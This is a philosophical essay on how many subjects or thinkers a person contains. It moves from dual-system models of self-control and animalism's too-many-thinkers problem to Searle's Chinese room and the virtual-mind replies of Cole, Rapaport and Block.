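In 2004 Samuel McClure and colleagues reported evidence of two such systems. They scanned people choosing between a smaller gift certificate and a larger, later one. Sometimes the smaller certificate was available the same day, and sometimes both were weeks away. Several regions, including the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, were more active when one of the options was immediate. Lateral prefrontal and parietal regions were active regardless of the delays, and relatively more active when people chose to wait. McClure's group concluded that an impatient system competes with a more patient one, much as the doer competes with the planner.

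But people also value an immediate reward more, so the extra activity might reflect its greater value and not its immediacy. Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher separated the two possibilities in 2007. They offered people 20 dollars now or a larger sum six hours to six months later, and used each person's choices to calculate how much the delayed sums were worth to them. Activity in the regions thought to drive impatient choices followed the value of the delayed sums. As the delay increased, this activity fell more steeply in impatient people than in patient ones. This is hard to explain if activity in those regions reflects only the value of immediate rewards.

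In a 2010 study, Kable and Glimcher also offered choices in which both rewards were at least 60 days away. The regions were no more active when an immediate reward was on offer than when none was. People were also no more patient when both rewards were far off, although Ainslie's formula predicts they would be. They seemed to measure delays from the earliest reward available. So a single rule of valuation fits the imaging results better than two systems do, but it may not be exactly Ainslie's rule.

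Most later research also supports a shared network for valuing rewards, with other regions influencing the choice. In 2010 Bernd Figner and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt the left lateral prefrontal cortex. People then chose immediate rewards more often, although their ratings of the rewards did not change. The region may therefore help people act on their valuations without producing a rival valuation of its own. It is still uncertain how the brain combines the size of a reward with its delay. Even if researchers found two valuation systems, these would not be enough to make two agents. The brain also processes colour and motion in partly separate systems, and we don't conclude from this that one agent sees a car's colour and another sees its motion.

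### Who has both desires

Models with literal selves risk a regress. If we explain a woman's failure to quit smoking by saying that the planner inside her was too weak-willed to control the doer, we then have to explain the planner's weakness of will, perhaps by a smaller planner and doer inside it. Daniel Dennett has argued that little agents are harmless in an explanation as long as each can do less than the whole, so that we eventually reach parts simple enough that a machine could do their work. Shefrin and Thaler's doer may be simple enough, since it wants only as much as it can get now, but something that simple is hardly an agent.

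A more serious objection is that inner conflict is something a person feels. Suppose the smoker is holding a cigarette and cannot decide whether to light it. If one subject had only the craving and another had only the wish to stop, neither would be torn, just as two neighbours can disagree about a fence without either having mixed feelings. The smoker is torn because she has both desires. If her craving and reluctance are also phenomenally unified, at least one subject experiences both.

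Someone who believes in literal selves could reply that the subject who wants to stop merely notices another subject's craving, as a nurse notices a patient's. But the smoker has to resist her craving, whereas a nurse can decide not to smoke without resisting the patient's. The smoker's body could still contain other subjects, but her being torn is no evidence of them.

The objection has less force against Schelling's model, in which the selves never have desires at the same time. It does not apply if two desires guide behaviour but no subject feels both.

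### One body and one agent

Christine Korsgaard argues in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989) that a person has to be a unified agent because she must act and has only one body to act with. If a woman wants to spend Saturday both at the sea and in the mountains, she cannot be in both places at once, so she has to settle the conflict. When she deliberates, she also regards herself as something over and above her desires that chooses between them, rather than waiting to find out which desire is stronger. On this account, the unity of an agent comes from the practical need to decide and does not depend on a soul or on a special relation between experiences.

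In later work, Korsgaard contrasts two ways of understanding Plato's divided soul. On one, reason and appetite fight until one wins, and the resulting action seems to belong to the winner and not to the person. On the other, the soul has something like a constitution, under which appetite makes proposals and reason decides for the whole, so the action is the person's own. She prefers the constitutional reading, on which the parts help explain how one agent acts.

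But having one body may not be enough to make one agent. Two people on a tandem bicycle have to agree on a route, but they are still two people. Korsgaard could answer that they act as one agent to the extent that they decide together and both accept the decision as theirs, as Rovane's vets do when they pool their reasons. But then a single agent may include more than one subject, and we cannot use her argument to count them. Reports of split-brain patients whose hands work against each other also suggest that needing to coordinate does not guarantee success.

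Conflict would be better evidence of two agents if each side made its own plans and adjusted them to what the other did, without any shared deliberation. Suppose a man says he is about to drive to work, but his left hand has put the car keys in a drawer. When he starts towards the drawer, the hand slips them into a coat pocket, and when he reaches for the coat, it drops them behind the sofa. He has no idea why. If the hand did this with many different objects and overcame new obstacles, a reflex or a habit would not explain its behaviour. We might have to suppose that the hand was guided by aims and beliefs that he could not take into account in his own decisions.

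The case for two agents would be much weaker if a friend's questions led him to realize that he dreaded going to work, and he could then weigh this dread against his need for the money. If he did so and the hand stopped hiding the keys, it would be more reasonable to say that he had been one agent all along, with a motive he had not recognized.

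## The too-many-thinkers problem

If a man's left hand keeps hiding his car keys, we may suspect a second agent because the hand's movements serve aims he does not share. Another argument for a second thinker applies to healthy people. If a person and the human animal sitting in her chair are two different things, both seem to think all her thoughts.

### The thinking-animal argument

Many philosophers follow Locke in holding that a person lasts as long as her psychology continues. Suppose surgeons move your cerebrum, the upper part of your brain, into another head. The person who wakes up with it will remember your life and have your plans, and most people judge that she will be you. Philosophers call this the transplant intuition. But the surgeons have moved only an organ, as they do in a kidney transplant. The animal it came from has not moved, and may still be breathing. So it seems you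 and that animal could end up in different places. Since nothing can be in a different place from itself, you and the animal must already be two things.

Olson (2003), in *An Argument for Animalism*, defends the opposite conclusion with an argument that involves no surgery:

1. There is a human animal sitting in your chair.
2. That animal is thinking.
3. You are the only thinking being sitting in your chair.
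4. Therefore, you are that animal.

The argument is valid. In the same way, if a plumber phoned this morning and Kim was the only person who phoned, then Kim is a plumber. Anyone who thinks that you are not an animal therefore has to reject a premise.

One could reject the first premise by holding that nothing survives the loss of a part. Organisms constantly gain and lose particles, so there would be no organisms, only a rapid succession of masses of matter. Few opponents of animalism go this far. Olson points out that if there are no animals, we cannot be parts of animals or things constituted by animals either, and these are among the main alternatives to our being animals.

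If the animal exists and thinks, and you are not the animal, there are two thinkers in your chair. Olson draws two further consequences. You believe that you are a person and not an animal, but the animal has the same reasons to believe this about itself, and it is mistaken, so you can't tell whether you are the one making the mistake. The animal also meets Locke's definition of a person, since it can think about itself just as you can. Either there are two persons in the chair, or something can have all your mental abilities without being a person, in which case it is hard to see why being a person matters.

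Brueckner and Buford (2009), in *Thinking Animals and Epistemology*, argue that an earlier version of Olson's argument depends on an implausible premise about knowledge. Even if they are right and you can know which thinker you are, there may still be two thinkers.

### Could the animal fail to think?

Shoemaker denies that the animal thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animalism* (2014) traces this to his functionalist view that a mental state's typical effects must occur in the same subject as the state. Suppose you are afraid of dogs, and surgeons move your cerebrum into another head. When a dog barks the next day, your fear makes the recipient run. If the fear and the running must have the same subject, you are the recipient. By this reasoning, any being with mental states goes where its psychology goes. Animals do not, so no animal has mental states.

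Shoemaker's principle fits ordinary life, where one person's fear never directly moves another person's legs. But an animalist would expect a transplant to be an exception, and can say that the donor's fear caused the recipient to run, just as a defect in a donor's heart might shorten the recipient's life.

Denying that the animal thinks also has consequences that are hard to accept. The animal has a healthy human brain and has been through school. If it can't think, Olson argues, no dog can either. In a later paper, *On Parfit's view that we are not human beings* (2015), Olson describes the result as a dualism of mind and life. What looks like one living, conscious being would really be two beings, one alive but not conscious and the other conscious but not alive.

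Shoemaker (2008), in *Persons, animals, and identity*, distinguishes "thin" properties, which two things in the same place share, from "thick" ones, which they do not. He classes mental properties as thick, so a person could have a headache without the animal in the same place having one. But the person and the animal may differ only in their pasts and futures. Noonan, in *The Thinking Animal Problem and Person Pronoun Revisionism*, objects that whether something is thinking now cannot depend on what will happen to it many years later.

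### Thinking through something else

Lynne Rudder Baker held that an animal constitutes a person in the way that a piece of marble constitutes a statue. The two can then have the same property in different ways. The marble would be three metres tall even if it were not a statue, so the statue has its height derivatively, through the marble. If the statue is ugly, the marble is ugly only because it constitutes the statue, so the marble has its ugliness derivatively.

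A first-person perspective is the ability to think of oneself as oneself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Baker thought that a person has this perspective in her own right and that the animal has it only through the person. On her view, when you think "I am late", the person is thinking in the full sense and the animal only derivatively. Baker could therefore say that "I" refers to the person.

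Pains and simple beliefs, by contrast, belong to the person only through the animal, which would have them even if it did not constitute a person, just as a dog has them. This is awkward if a subject is whatever has experiences, because Baker said that you are the person, but on her view the animal has your toothache in its own right.

Baker also said that you are an animal but not *merely* an animal. Olson objects in *Replies* that "merely" makes no difference. If you are an animal, and every animal was once an embryo, then you were once an embryo, whatever else you may be. But on Baker's view you were never an embryo, because a person begins only when there is a first-person perspective. So by "you are an animal" she must mean that an animal constitutes you, which leaves both you and the animal in the chair.

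Derek Parfit argued that a human animal thinks by having a part that thinks, and that this part is the person. Likewise, an animal sneezes by having a nose that sneezes, and nobody worries that there are too many sneezers. Olson compares the animal to a locomotive, which is powerful because it has a powerful engine.

Parfit's view deals well with a case that troubles animalists. Suppose surgeons keep your cerebrum alive in a vat, where it goes on thinking. The thinker in the vat does not seem to be an animal. If she began to exist during the operation, the surgeons created a person just by cutting away the tissue around her. If she already existed, there were two thinkers inside your skin all along, and animalists have a too-many-thinkers problem of their own. On Parfit's view, there was only one person, who existed before the operation and survived it.

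One objection is that if you were only the thinking part of your body, you would weigh about three pounds. Parfit replied that we can say we weigh what our bodies weigh, just as we say we have been splashed with mud when only our trousers have. It is harder to say what the thinking part is. If it is the cerebrum, it could outlast your whole psychology, because a machine might erase every memory and leave the organ intact. Olson argues that Parfit's view is inconsistent with every account on which people last as long as their psychology does, including Parfit's own. Parfit preferred to say that the person is related to the cerebrum roughly as an animal is to its body. But then a cerebrum and a person may both be in the same place, and we can ask again which of them is thinking.

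### What "I" refers to

Noonan offers a way out for someone who accepts that the animal thinks and that it is not the person. He relies on a rule about first-person thoughts, which are thoughts that someone would express with the word "I":

1. First-person thoughts refer only to persons.
2. Every person lasts by psychological continuity.
3. Some normal adult human animals do not, since they were once foetuses with no psychology like their present one.
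4. All normal adult human animals think true first-person thoughts.
5. Therefore, some human animals have first-person thoughts that are not about themselves but about persons.

When the animal thinks "I am a person", its thought is about the person and is true, so neither thinker makes a mistake. The drawback is that an animal clever enough to do philosophy can't think about itself as "I". Noonan denies that this is a mysterious disability. A woman who never marries is never a bride, whatever her other qualities, because being a bride requires a certain history. Being what "I" refers to likewise requires a certain past and future. He concedes that it is a very good question why it should, and he thinks the only answer is the transplant intuition.

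Noonan's rule removes the doubt about which thinker you are, but it does not reduce the number of subjects. If the animal has a toothache and thinks "I am in pain", its thought is about the person, but the animal is still in pain. Noonan notes a similar problem about dogs. People are just as ready to say that Fido would go wherever his cerebrum went, and it is just as obvious that the animal in Fido's basket thinks. There would then be two thinkers in the basket, although neither could wonder which one it was.

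### Countless candidates

Other things besides a human animal seem to be thinking in your chair. Zimmerman points out that Olson's argument has a general form: there is a human-shaped F in the room, it is thinking, and you are the only thinker in the room, so you are an F. F can be "human animal" or "mere body". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends the problem to parts of the animal. All of you except your right leg includes a working brain, so a similar argument would show that you are that part.

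You can't be all of these things. Peter van Inwagen holds that only living organisms have parts, so no object consists of all of you except your leg. This would rescue Olson's argument, but it also implies that there are no tables or chairs, which few people will accept unless they already hold van Inwagen's view.

Peter Unger described a similar difficulty about the edges of ordinary things in *The Problem of the Many* (1980). A cloud has no sharp boundary, so many slightly different collections of droplets seem equally good candidates to be the cloud. People have fuzzy edges too. Suppose 20 atoms on the surface of your skin are neither clearly part of you nor clearly not. We can include or leave out each one, so 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, different collections of atoms might be you. They all contain the same brain, so if one of them is thinking, it is hard to see why the others are not.

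David Lewis replied in *Many, but Almost One* (1993), using the example of a cat that is shedding. He gave two answers, which can work together. The first is that nobody has decided exactly which of the candidates the word "cat" applies to, but every reasonable way of deciding would select just one, so it is true that there is one cat on the mat. The second is that the candidates overlap almost completely, and for everyday purposes people count things that are almost identical as one.

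This is a good account of how people count cats, but a less satisfying one of how many subjects feel a toothache. If a million candidates are in pain, applying the word "subject" to only one of them leaves the others in pain. Unger later argued that such a crowd is much harder to accept for conscious beings than for clouds, and he took this as a reason to think that we may not be material things. A defender of Lewis's answer can reply that the candidates share one brain and one episode of pain, so relieving it for one relieves it for all.

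The candidates would also share a single stream of consciousness, so even a million of them would be no reason to count a second subject in the sense that matters for a split-brain patient, whose experiences of "key" and "ring" may not be unified.

### A host and its realized mind

The problem is different when two subjects have different thoughts. Suppose that Searle's man, the host, has memorized his rules and by following them produces another mind, the realized mind, which understands Chinese. The host wonders in English when he can stop for lunch, while the realized mind thinks about the hamburger in the story. Because their thoughts differ, each can easily tell which one it is. The philosopher David Cole argues from such differences that the realized mind is not the host.

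The too-many-thinkers problem returns if any thought that occurs in the host belongs to him. Olson asks what could stop a human animal from using its brain to think, and the realized mind has no brain but the man's. If activity in that brain amounts to understanding the story, it seems that the man understands it, although he sincerely denies this in English. Then two beings understand the story, the man and the realized mind. But if the man understands it, we no longer need a realized mind to explain who does. He could be one fragmented subject who can use what he understands only when answering in Chinese.

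To avoid this result, a defender of the realized mind has to explain why its thoughts are not also the man's. Pointing out that a being need not do everything that happens inside it helps only a little. A baby can hiccup inside a pregnant woman who is not hiccuping, but the baby has its own diaphragm, while the realized mind has no neurons of its own. A novelist is a closer comparison. She may work out in detail how her villain would plan a murder without planning one herself, but nobody concludes that the villain is really planning it. The example shows that someone can go through a train of thought without adopting it, but not that the thoughts belong to someone else.

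On Shoemaker's account of mental states, the states that produce the Chinese answers belong to a separate thinker if they combine with one another but never with the man's English beliefs. However, this account also implies that the human animal would not think in either language.

On Parfit's view, we would look for a thinking part for each mind. If the same regions of the cerebrum do the thinking for both minds, there seems to be only one such part, and so only one person. A follower of Baker could perhaps say that one animal constitutes two persons, as one folded sheet of paper might be both a letter and a toy boat. But Baker thought persons have their pains through the animal that constitutes them. If both persons get their pains from the same animal, each would seem to feel the other's pains.

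### Rules against one subject inside another

Counting subjects would be simpler if no subject could contain or overlap another. Several philosophers and scientists have proposed rules of this kind, but these rules select different candidates.

In 1967 Hilary Putnam proposed that an organism can feel pain if it has a suitable functional organization. He added that no such organism can be divided into parts that each have an organization of this kind. This condition prevents a swarm of bees from counting as a single being in pain if each bee can feel pain. On this view, if each hemisphere of a split-brain patient has the right organization, there are two subjects, and the whole patient is not a third.

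Critics call the clause ad hoc. If pain depends on how a thing is organized, it is unclear why having sentient parts should stop that thing from feeling pain. In 1978 Block imagined a region of space where tiny creatures build spacecraft that behave exactly like elementary particles. A traveller eats the local food until her body consists of these craft. Her brain works as it did before, so it would be hard to believe that she had stopped feeling pain just because her particles now contained creatures.

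Sider (2003), in *Maximality and Microphysical Supervenience*, argues that being conscious is a maximal property, which means, roughly, that large parts of a conscious thing are not themselves conscious. Being a house is also maximal. All of a house except one window is not a second house, although it would have been a house if the window had never existed. Suppose that Mary has lost a finger and Martha has not. All of Martha except that finger, which Sider calls "Martha-minus", could be just like Mary, atom for atom. On Sider's view, Mary is conscious but Martha-minus is not, because Martha-minus is part of a larger conscious being.

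Sider's rule makes a thing's consciousness depend on facts outside it. *Maximality and Consciousness* (Merricks 2003) describes a person who loses one atom from a finger. Under the rule, the remaining atoms did not compose a conscious being before the loss but do afterwards, although nothing about those atoms or their arrangement has changed.

Sider agrees that a single atom cannot make the difference between having a rich conscious life and having none. He says Martha-minus is "conscious*", meaning that it meets every requirement for consciousness except that of not being part of a larger thing of the same kind. He attributes this last requirement to convenience, since people want a manageable number of things to count and name. He also thinks the many conscious* beings are harmless, because they share a brain and nearly all their other parts.

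Merricks objects that if there are many beings in his chair for whom everything seems just as it does for him, refusing to call most of them "conscious" does not make them any easier to believe in. He could not tell by introspection whether he was conscious or merely conscious*. If there were so many conscious beings in his chair, some of them would not survive a haircut, and he would have to worry that he was one of those.

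Merricks is right that Sider's rule does not reduce the number of beings with experiences, if being conscious* is enough for having them. His own solution is that there is only one conscious being in the chair. Its drawback is his conclusion that the properties and arrangement of atoms do not determine whether they compose a conscious being. Sider thinks that the success of physics is a good reason to reject this conclusion and accept that there are many conscious* beings in the chair.

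Koch applied integrated information theory to split-brain patients. Under the theory's exclusion postulate, when systems overlap, only the one with the most integrated information is conscious. Integrated information is roughly a measure of how far a system's causal power over itself exceeds what its parts would have separately. On this theory, two people in conversation count as two subjects, because the connections within each brain are far richer than those between the brains.

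This rule also makes consciousness depend on outside facts. Suppose engineers connect a woman's brain to her brother's. Her brain has 40 units of integrated information, and the connected pair has 39. If a change in her brother's brain raises the pair's total to 41, she is no longer a subject, even if nothing in her own head has changed.

Defenders of the theory do not think the postulate is ad hoc, because they base it on the claim that every experience is definite and has borders. Mary's experience at the red light includes the song but not the thoughts of the driver behind her. But the borders of one experience do not rule out another experience arising from some of the same neurons.

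Panpsychists, who hold that every physical thing is associated with consciousness, may not need to posit subjects inside subjects. *Is IIT compatible with Russellian panpsychism?* allows that the particles in a conscious brain region may be conscious only in the sense that they form part of a greater conscious whole. *Combining Minds* instead proposes that one unified field of experience can include experiences that belong to distinct component subjects. Each experience would indicate the others it is unified with, somewhat as seeing the front of a cup gives a sense of its hidden back. If this account works, the unity of the whole does not rule out subjects among its parts.

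The rules give different results for a host and its realized mind. Merricks interprets Sider's rule as excluding a being only when it is part of a larger being with the same thoughts.

| Rule | Verdict on the host and the realized mind |
|---|---|
| Putnam's clause | If the two minds use separate parts of the brain, there can be two subjects, but the whole man is not one of them. If they use the same parts, the clause does not apply. |
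| Maximality | No verdict, because the two minds have different thoughts. |
| Exclusion postulate | At most one subject if the two minds' physical systems overlap, and possibly two if they do not. |

Therefore, only the exclusion postulate could rule out a realized mind that uses the same neurons as its host. But if the system that runs the program had more integrated information than the system the man uses to think in English, the postulate would rule out the man's English-speaking mind instead.

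## The man who memorizes the Chinese program

These rules matter for Searle's man only if running a program can produce a second thinker. In the original version, the man sits in a locked room with a ledger of instructions in English, some scratch paper and three batches of Chinese writing. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, but to him they are all squiggles. He can answer the questions well without understanding the story. A computer running the same program has nothing that the man lacks, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand the story either.

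### From the room to the man's head

Defenders of the systems reply agree that the man does not understand Chinese. They say that the whole system does, and that he is only one part of it, along with the ledger, the paper and the stored symbols. Searle found it absurd that a man and some "bits of paper" could together understand what the man alone does not. A letter in The New York Review of Books objected that this phrase makes the system sound too small, and suggested imagining a person together with the Library of Congress and its staff.

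Searle's main answer does not depend on the size of the system. He lets the man memorize the ledger and the symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Every part of the system is now inside the man.
2. The man does not understand Chinese.
3. If a man does not understand something, no part of him understands it.
4. Therefore, nothing in the system understands Chinese.

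Searle gives little support for the third premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Jack Copeland objects that modules in our brains solve the equations we need to catch a cricket ball, although most of us could not solve them ourselves. So a part can do something the whole person cannot. The example is less effective against a premise about understanding, because few people think such a module understands its equations.

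Searle also considered the suggestion that the man contains one subsystem for English and another for Chinese. He replied that the two are not remotely alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He added that the Chinese subsystem is part of the English one, because the man produces the Chinese by following rules in English. But the fact that he follows rules in English does not settle what the whole activity is. For example, someone could play brilliant chess by following rules about patterns of dots, without knowing that chess exists.

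### A mind distinct from the man and the system

The virtual-mind reply holds that running the program creates a further mind, which understands Chinese although neither the man nor the whole system does. The analogy is with a virtual machine, a computer that exists only because software on another computer imitates it. *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1990) similarly compares the memorizing man to a computer running an interpreter, a program that carries out the instructions of another program. John Haugeland holds that the man's failure to understand Chinese is irrelevant, because the man only does the work that produces the other mind.

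Cole argues that Searle's example seems persuasive partly because it leaves out most of the conversation. The programs Searle discussed could answer only a few questions about restaurants, but he meant his conclusion to cover any conversation real people might have. Suppose people ask in Chinese how tall the speaker is, what she had for breakfast and what she thinks of Mao. The answers describe Lin, a short retired teacher in Chengdu who had rice porridge and loves opera. "Lin" here names whoever gives the Chinese answers, if anyone does. The man is tall, had toast and can't stand opera, and none of this affects the answers. Cole concludes that if anyone understands the questions, it is someone with Lin's beliefs and tastes.

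### Cole's argument from two programs

In 1991 Cole added a second language. Suppose the man's program also answers questions in Korean, as Park, a young fisherman in Busan. No information passes between the Chinese and Korean parts of the program, and when people ask Park in Korean whether he knows Chinese, the answer is no. Rapaport, in *Computer Processes and Virtual Persons*, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

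1. Lin is not Park.
2. Lin is the man if and only if Park is the man.
3. So either Lin and Park are both the man, or neither is.
4. If both were the man, Lin would be Park.
5. Therefore, neither of them is the man.

The second premise is plausible because the man does the same kind of work for both, so there is no reason to identify him with only one of them. The fourth step follows because two things that are each identical to the man are identical to each other. The argument therefore depends mainly on the first premise.

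Cole supports that premise by noting that Lin and Park seem to have different memories and knowledge, including traits that no single mind could have together. But one person can have conflicting beliefs. A critic could say that one fragmented mind believes it comes from Chengdu when it uses Chinese and from Busan when it uses Korean. This is harder to accept than Lewis's fragmented beliefs about Princeton, because his fragments overlapped and he eventually put them together. Lin and Park share nothing and could never exchange information unless someone changed the program.

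The first premise also assumes that Lin and Park exist. As Rapaport points out, the argument shows that there are at most two minds, because it doesn't address whether anything understands Chinese or Korean.

Cole's other argument is that someone else could take over the man's job while the conversation continued. Suppose the man's niece memorizes the rules and the current state of the conversation, and replaces him on Tuesday. Lin's answers pick up the discussion of opera where it stopped on Monday. If one mind took part on both days, it can't have been the man on Monday and the niece on Tuesday, because they are different people. The argument assumes that the same mind continued, rather than being replaced by a new one with the same apparent memories. Anyone who thinks that a person lasts as long as her psychology continues has reason to accept this assumption, but an animalist does not.

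### Implementation without identity

Rapaport thinks the relevant relation between the man and Lin is implementation, not identity. The man implements Lin in roughly the sense that Lin's program runs because of what he does. One thing can implement two others without making them identical, just as one computer can run a chess program and a payroll program. Different people can also implement the same thing, so the niece can take over from the man.

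He also says that the man implements a process, which is a running program. A process consists of the program's text and a record of its current state, such as which instruction comes next. Even if one text contains the rules for both languages, Lin and Park are two processes, because the record divides into two parts that do not affect each other.

This amendment blocks the inference from "Lin is not the man" to "the man does not understand Chinese", without identifying Lin with the man. Rapaport thinks the man understands Chinese because he implements a process that understands it. Rapaport compares the man to someone who adds two numbers by pressing calculator buttons as instructed, whether or not she realizes she is adding. She may also be adding the same numbers in her head by another method. The man likewise has two unrelated ways of understanding a language, one for English and one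 for Chinese.

The comparison works better for adding than for understanding. If she presses buttons that produce a standard deviation, we might say she has calculated one, but not that she understands what a standard deviation is. Rapaport says that the man understands Chinese without knowing that he does. But the man also doesn't know what happens in the story, such as whether anyone ate a hamburger. If he nevertheless understands the story, he and Lin both think about the hamburger, and the too-many-thinkers problem returns.

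It is also unclear what sort of thing Lin would be. Olson (2019), in *The Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that if a computer's activity produces thought, some being must be doing the thinking. That being might be the computer, a part of it, the running program or something else. A process seems a poor candidate, because a process is something that happens, like a waltz, and not something that thinks. In a letter to Cole, Rapaport revised his view to say that understanding is a process and that a machine, virtual or physical, does the understanding.

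### Searle's demand for independent grounds

Cole's arguments are about who Lin would be if she existed. Searle asks what independent grounds there are for thinking that anything in the man understands Chinese, and finds only that the man follows a program and gives the right answers. But Searle devised the example to challenge the idea that these are enough for understanding, so it begs the question to reply that something must understand because the answers are right. He adds that a stomach also processes information under some description, and we don't conclude that it understands anything.

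The comparison with a stomach is not very persuasive, because a defender of the virtual-mind reply can say that only some programs produce understanding. Digestion, unlike the program the man memorizes, does not produce sensible answers to new questions.

Searle also says that we attribute mental states to dogs and monkeys because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and because their bodies are made of the same kind of stuff as ours. In the man's case, we can explain every Chinese answer by the rules he follows, so we don't need to suppose that Lin understands anything. But we could in principle explain a Chinese neighbour's answers by the firing of her neurons, and we would not conclude that she understands nothing. Searle replies that neurons have causal powers that rule-following lacks, but the example of the man does not establish this theory about brains.

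In *Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind*, Hayes, Harnad and colleagues (1992) disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Donald Perlis, a computer scientist, points out that Searle claims to have refuted the theory that running the right program produces a mind. According to that theory, the mind would exist at a higher level than the man's rule-following and he would be unaware of it, so the theory predicts his ignorance of Chinese.

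Stevan Harnad, a psychologist, replies that Searle's argument is meant not as a proof but as a reason to reject a theory that seemed plausible, because it shows that the theory has an implausible consequence. He also asks whether a person who does mathematics by rote, without understanding it, contains a virtual mind that does. In an exchange with Dyer, Harnad doubted that merely memorizing and manipulating meaningless symbols "gives birth to a second mind".

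Perlis rightly says that Searle has not ruled out a second mind, but doesn't claim to have proved that there is one. Harnad's question is a problem for anyone who does claim to have proved it, because they would have to say what the Chinese program has that the rote mathematics lacks.

The computer scientist Patrick Hayes doubts that the man is running the program, and proposes a test. While the man is working out an answer in Chinese, someone asks him in English how it is going. If he tells the questioner to be quiet because he is trying to keep track of the rules, Hayes thinks the man is only simulating a computer, as a programmer does when checking code with a pencil. Block answers that deciding to follow rules is one way of becoming a mechanism that follows them, so the interruption shows only that the implementation is defective.

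Whoever is right about that, the test shows that the man and Lin are unequal. He can stop running the program in the middle of one of her sentences, and she can't make him continue.

### Applying the tests for disunity

The man cannot access whatever knowledge the Chinese answers express, but inaccessibility alone is not enough for a second subject. An ordinary speaker has tacit knowledge of grammar and can't state the rules her brain uses to process the sentences she understands, yet she is only one subject. The man differs from her in that he can state every rule but understands none of the sentences.

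The information in the Chinese answers also combines with other information more freely than a rule of grammar does. If someone tells Lin in Chinese that the opera house has burned down, the reply may be that she will have to cancel her plans for Friday. By Stich's standard, the information looks more like a belief than a subdoxastic state. But the reply is evidence of a belief only if it expresses a mental state at all.

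Lin's reported memories, goals and self-description differ from the man's. She describes a childhood in Chengdu, hopes to visit her sister and says that she knows no English. In a passage on Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's page *Block's Reply*, Block imagines a program of this kind controlling the man's behaviour during working hours. If someone speaks to him in English, he asks them in Chinese to speak Chinese. At five o'clock he stops work and reacts to Chinese as any person who speaks only English would. Block says that the man and the Chinese system "cohabit one body", and compares them to multiple personalities who are unaware of each other. He concludes that the man's unawareness of the system's thoughts does not show that the system has none.

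Block's conclusion is correct, but the comparison can't show that the system has thoughts. When a patient with dissociative identity disorder speaks as an alter, nobody doubts that someone is thinking, and the dispute is over whether it is the same person as before. With Lin, the dispute is over whether there is any thinking besides the man's. Her memories are also weaker evidence than an alter's, because the patient at least had a childhood, whereas a programmer may have invented Lin's childhood.

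Access unity fails in a similar way. Suppose it is raining and the story is about a hamburger. The man can report the rain in English but not the hamburger, while the Chinese answers mention the hamburger but not the rain. Nobody can report the two together or use both in a decision. So if Lin has a thought about the hamburger, it is not access-unified with the man's experience of the rain. But if she has no thoughts, there is no second state for the man's experience to be disunified from.

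The remaining question is whether Lin has any experiences. Perlis thinks that if she did, she would know nothing of the man's effort in producing each sound. The physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that someone could produce an understanding by carrying out a program without it affecting his own consciousness at all. Split-brain patients make such a separation less strange, because the right hemisphere may have experiences that the speaking side does not notice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christian Kaernbach reported an empirical test of the virtual-mind theory with negative results. Such results are hard to interpret, because people who disagree about whether Lin exists may still expect the same behavior from the man.

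Something that understands Chinese might still not be a subject. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle thinks the intentionality of real thought is conscious. Someone who rejects this could hold that the program produces understanding without experience. Lin would then have a mind, but the man would still be the only subject in his body.

### How far the comparison with a split brain goes

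A split-brain patient may say "ring" while her left hand picks out a key. Like the man, she has one body that produces two sets of responses, and she cannot explain one of them. But her right hemisphere is made of the same kind of tissue as her left, and people who have lost almost a whole hemisphere can function reasonably well. We therefore have grounds for thinking the right hemisphere is conscious that do not depend on her responses in the experiment. Searle asks for grounds of this kind, and nobody has given any for Lin.

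The two hemispheres also work side by side, whereas Lin depends on the man for every step. Perlis describes the man and Lin as levels, with the man's work producing Lin much as the work of his neurons produces his own mind. The man is no less real for depending on his neurons, so Lin's dependence on him doesn't count against her. But because of that dependence, there is no separate part of the brain that researchers could examine for signs that she is conscious.

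### Two conclusions

There are two claims that someone could make about the man:

- If something understands the Chinese questions, it is not the man.
- Something understands the Chinese questions.

The failures of access and the differences in memory, goals and self-description support the first claim. They don't prove it. Rapaport holds that the man understands too, and an animalist may say that any thought in the man's head belongs to the one animal. But if there are thoughts behind the Chinese answers, they are so isolated from the man's other thoughts that there is a good case for counting a second mind.

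The same evidence cannot establish the second claim, that something understands Chinese. If we know which program the man is following and that he follows it correctly, we can predict that the Chinese answers will describe Lin's life and not the man's, whether or not anything understands Chinese. The answers are equally likely either way, so by Bayes's theorem they leave the odds unchanged. Adding a third language or a more detailed childhood would not help, because we could predict those answers from the program too.

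The man's sincere statement that he doesn't understand Chinese is no better evidence against U. He would say this whether Lin understood Chinese or nothing in him did. To change the odds, we need a theory of what produces understanding, and Searle and his opponents disagree about that.

If Searle is right, the man is one ordinary subject with an exceptional memory for rules. He is not even fragmented, because he has no knowledge of Chinese that some part of him could fail to access.
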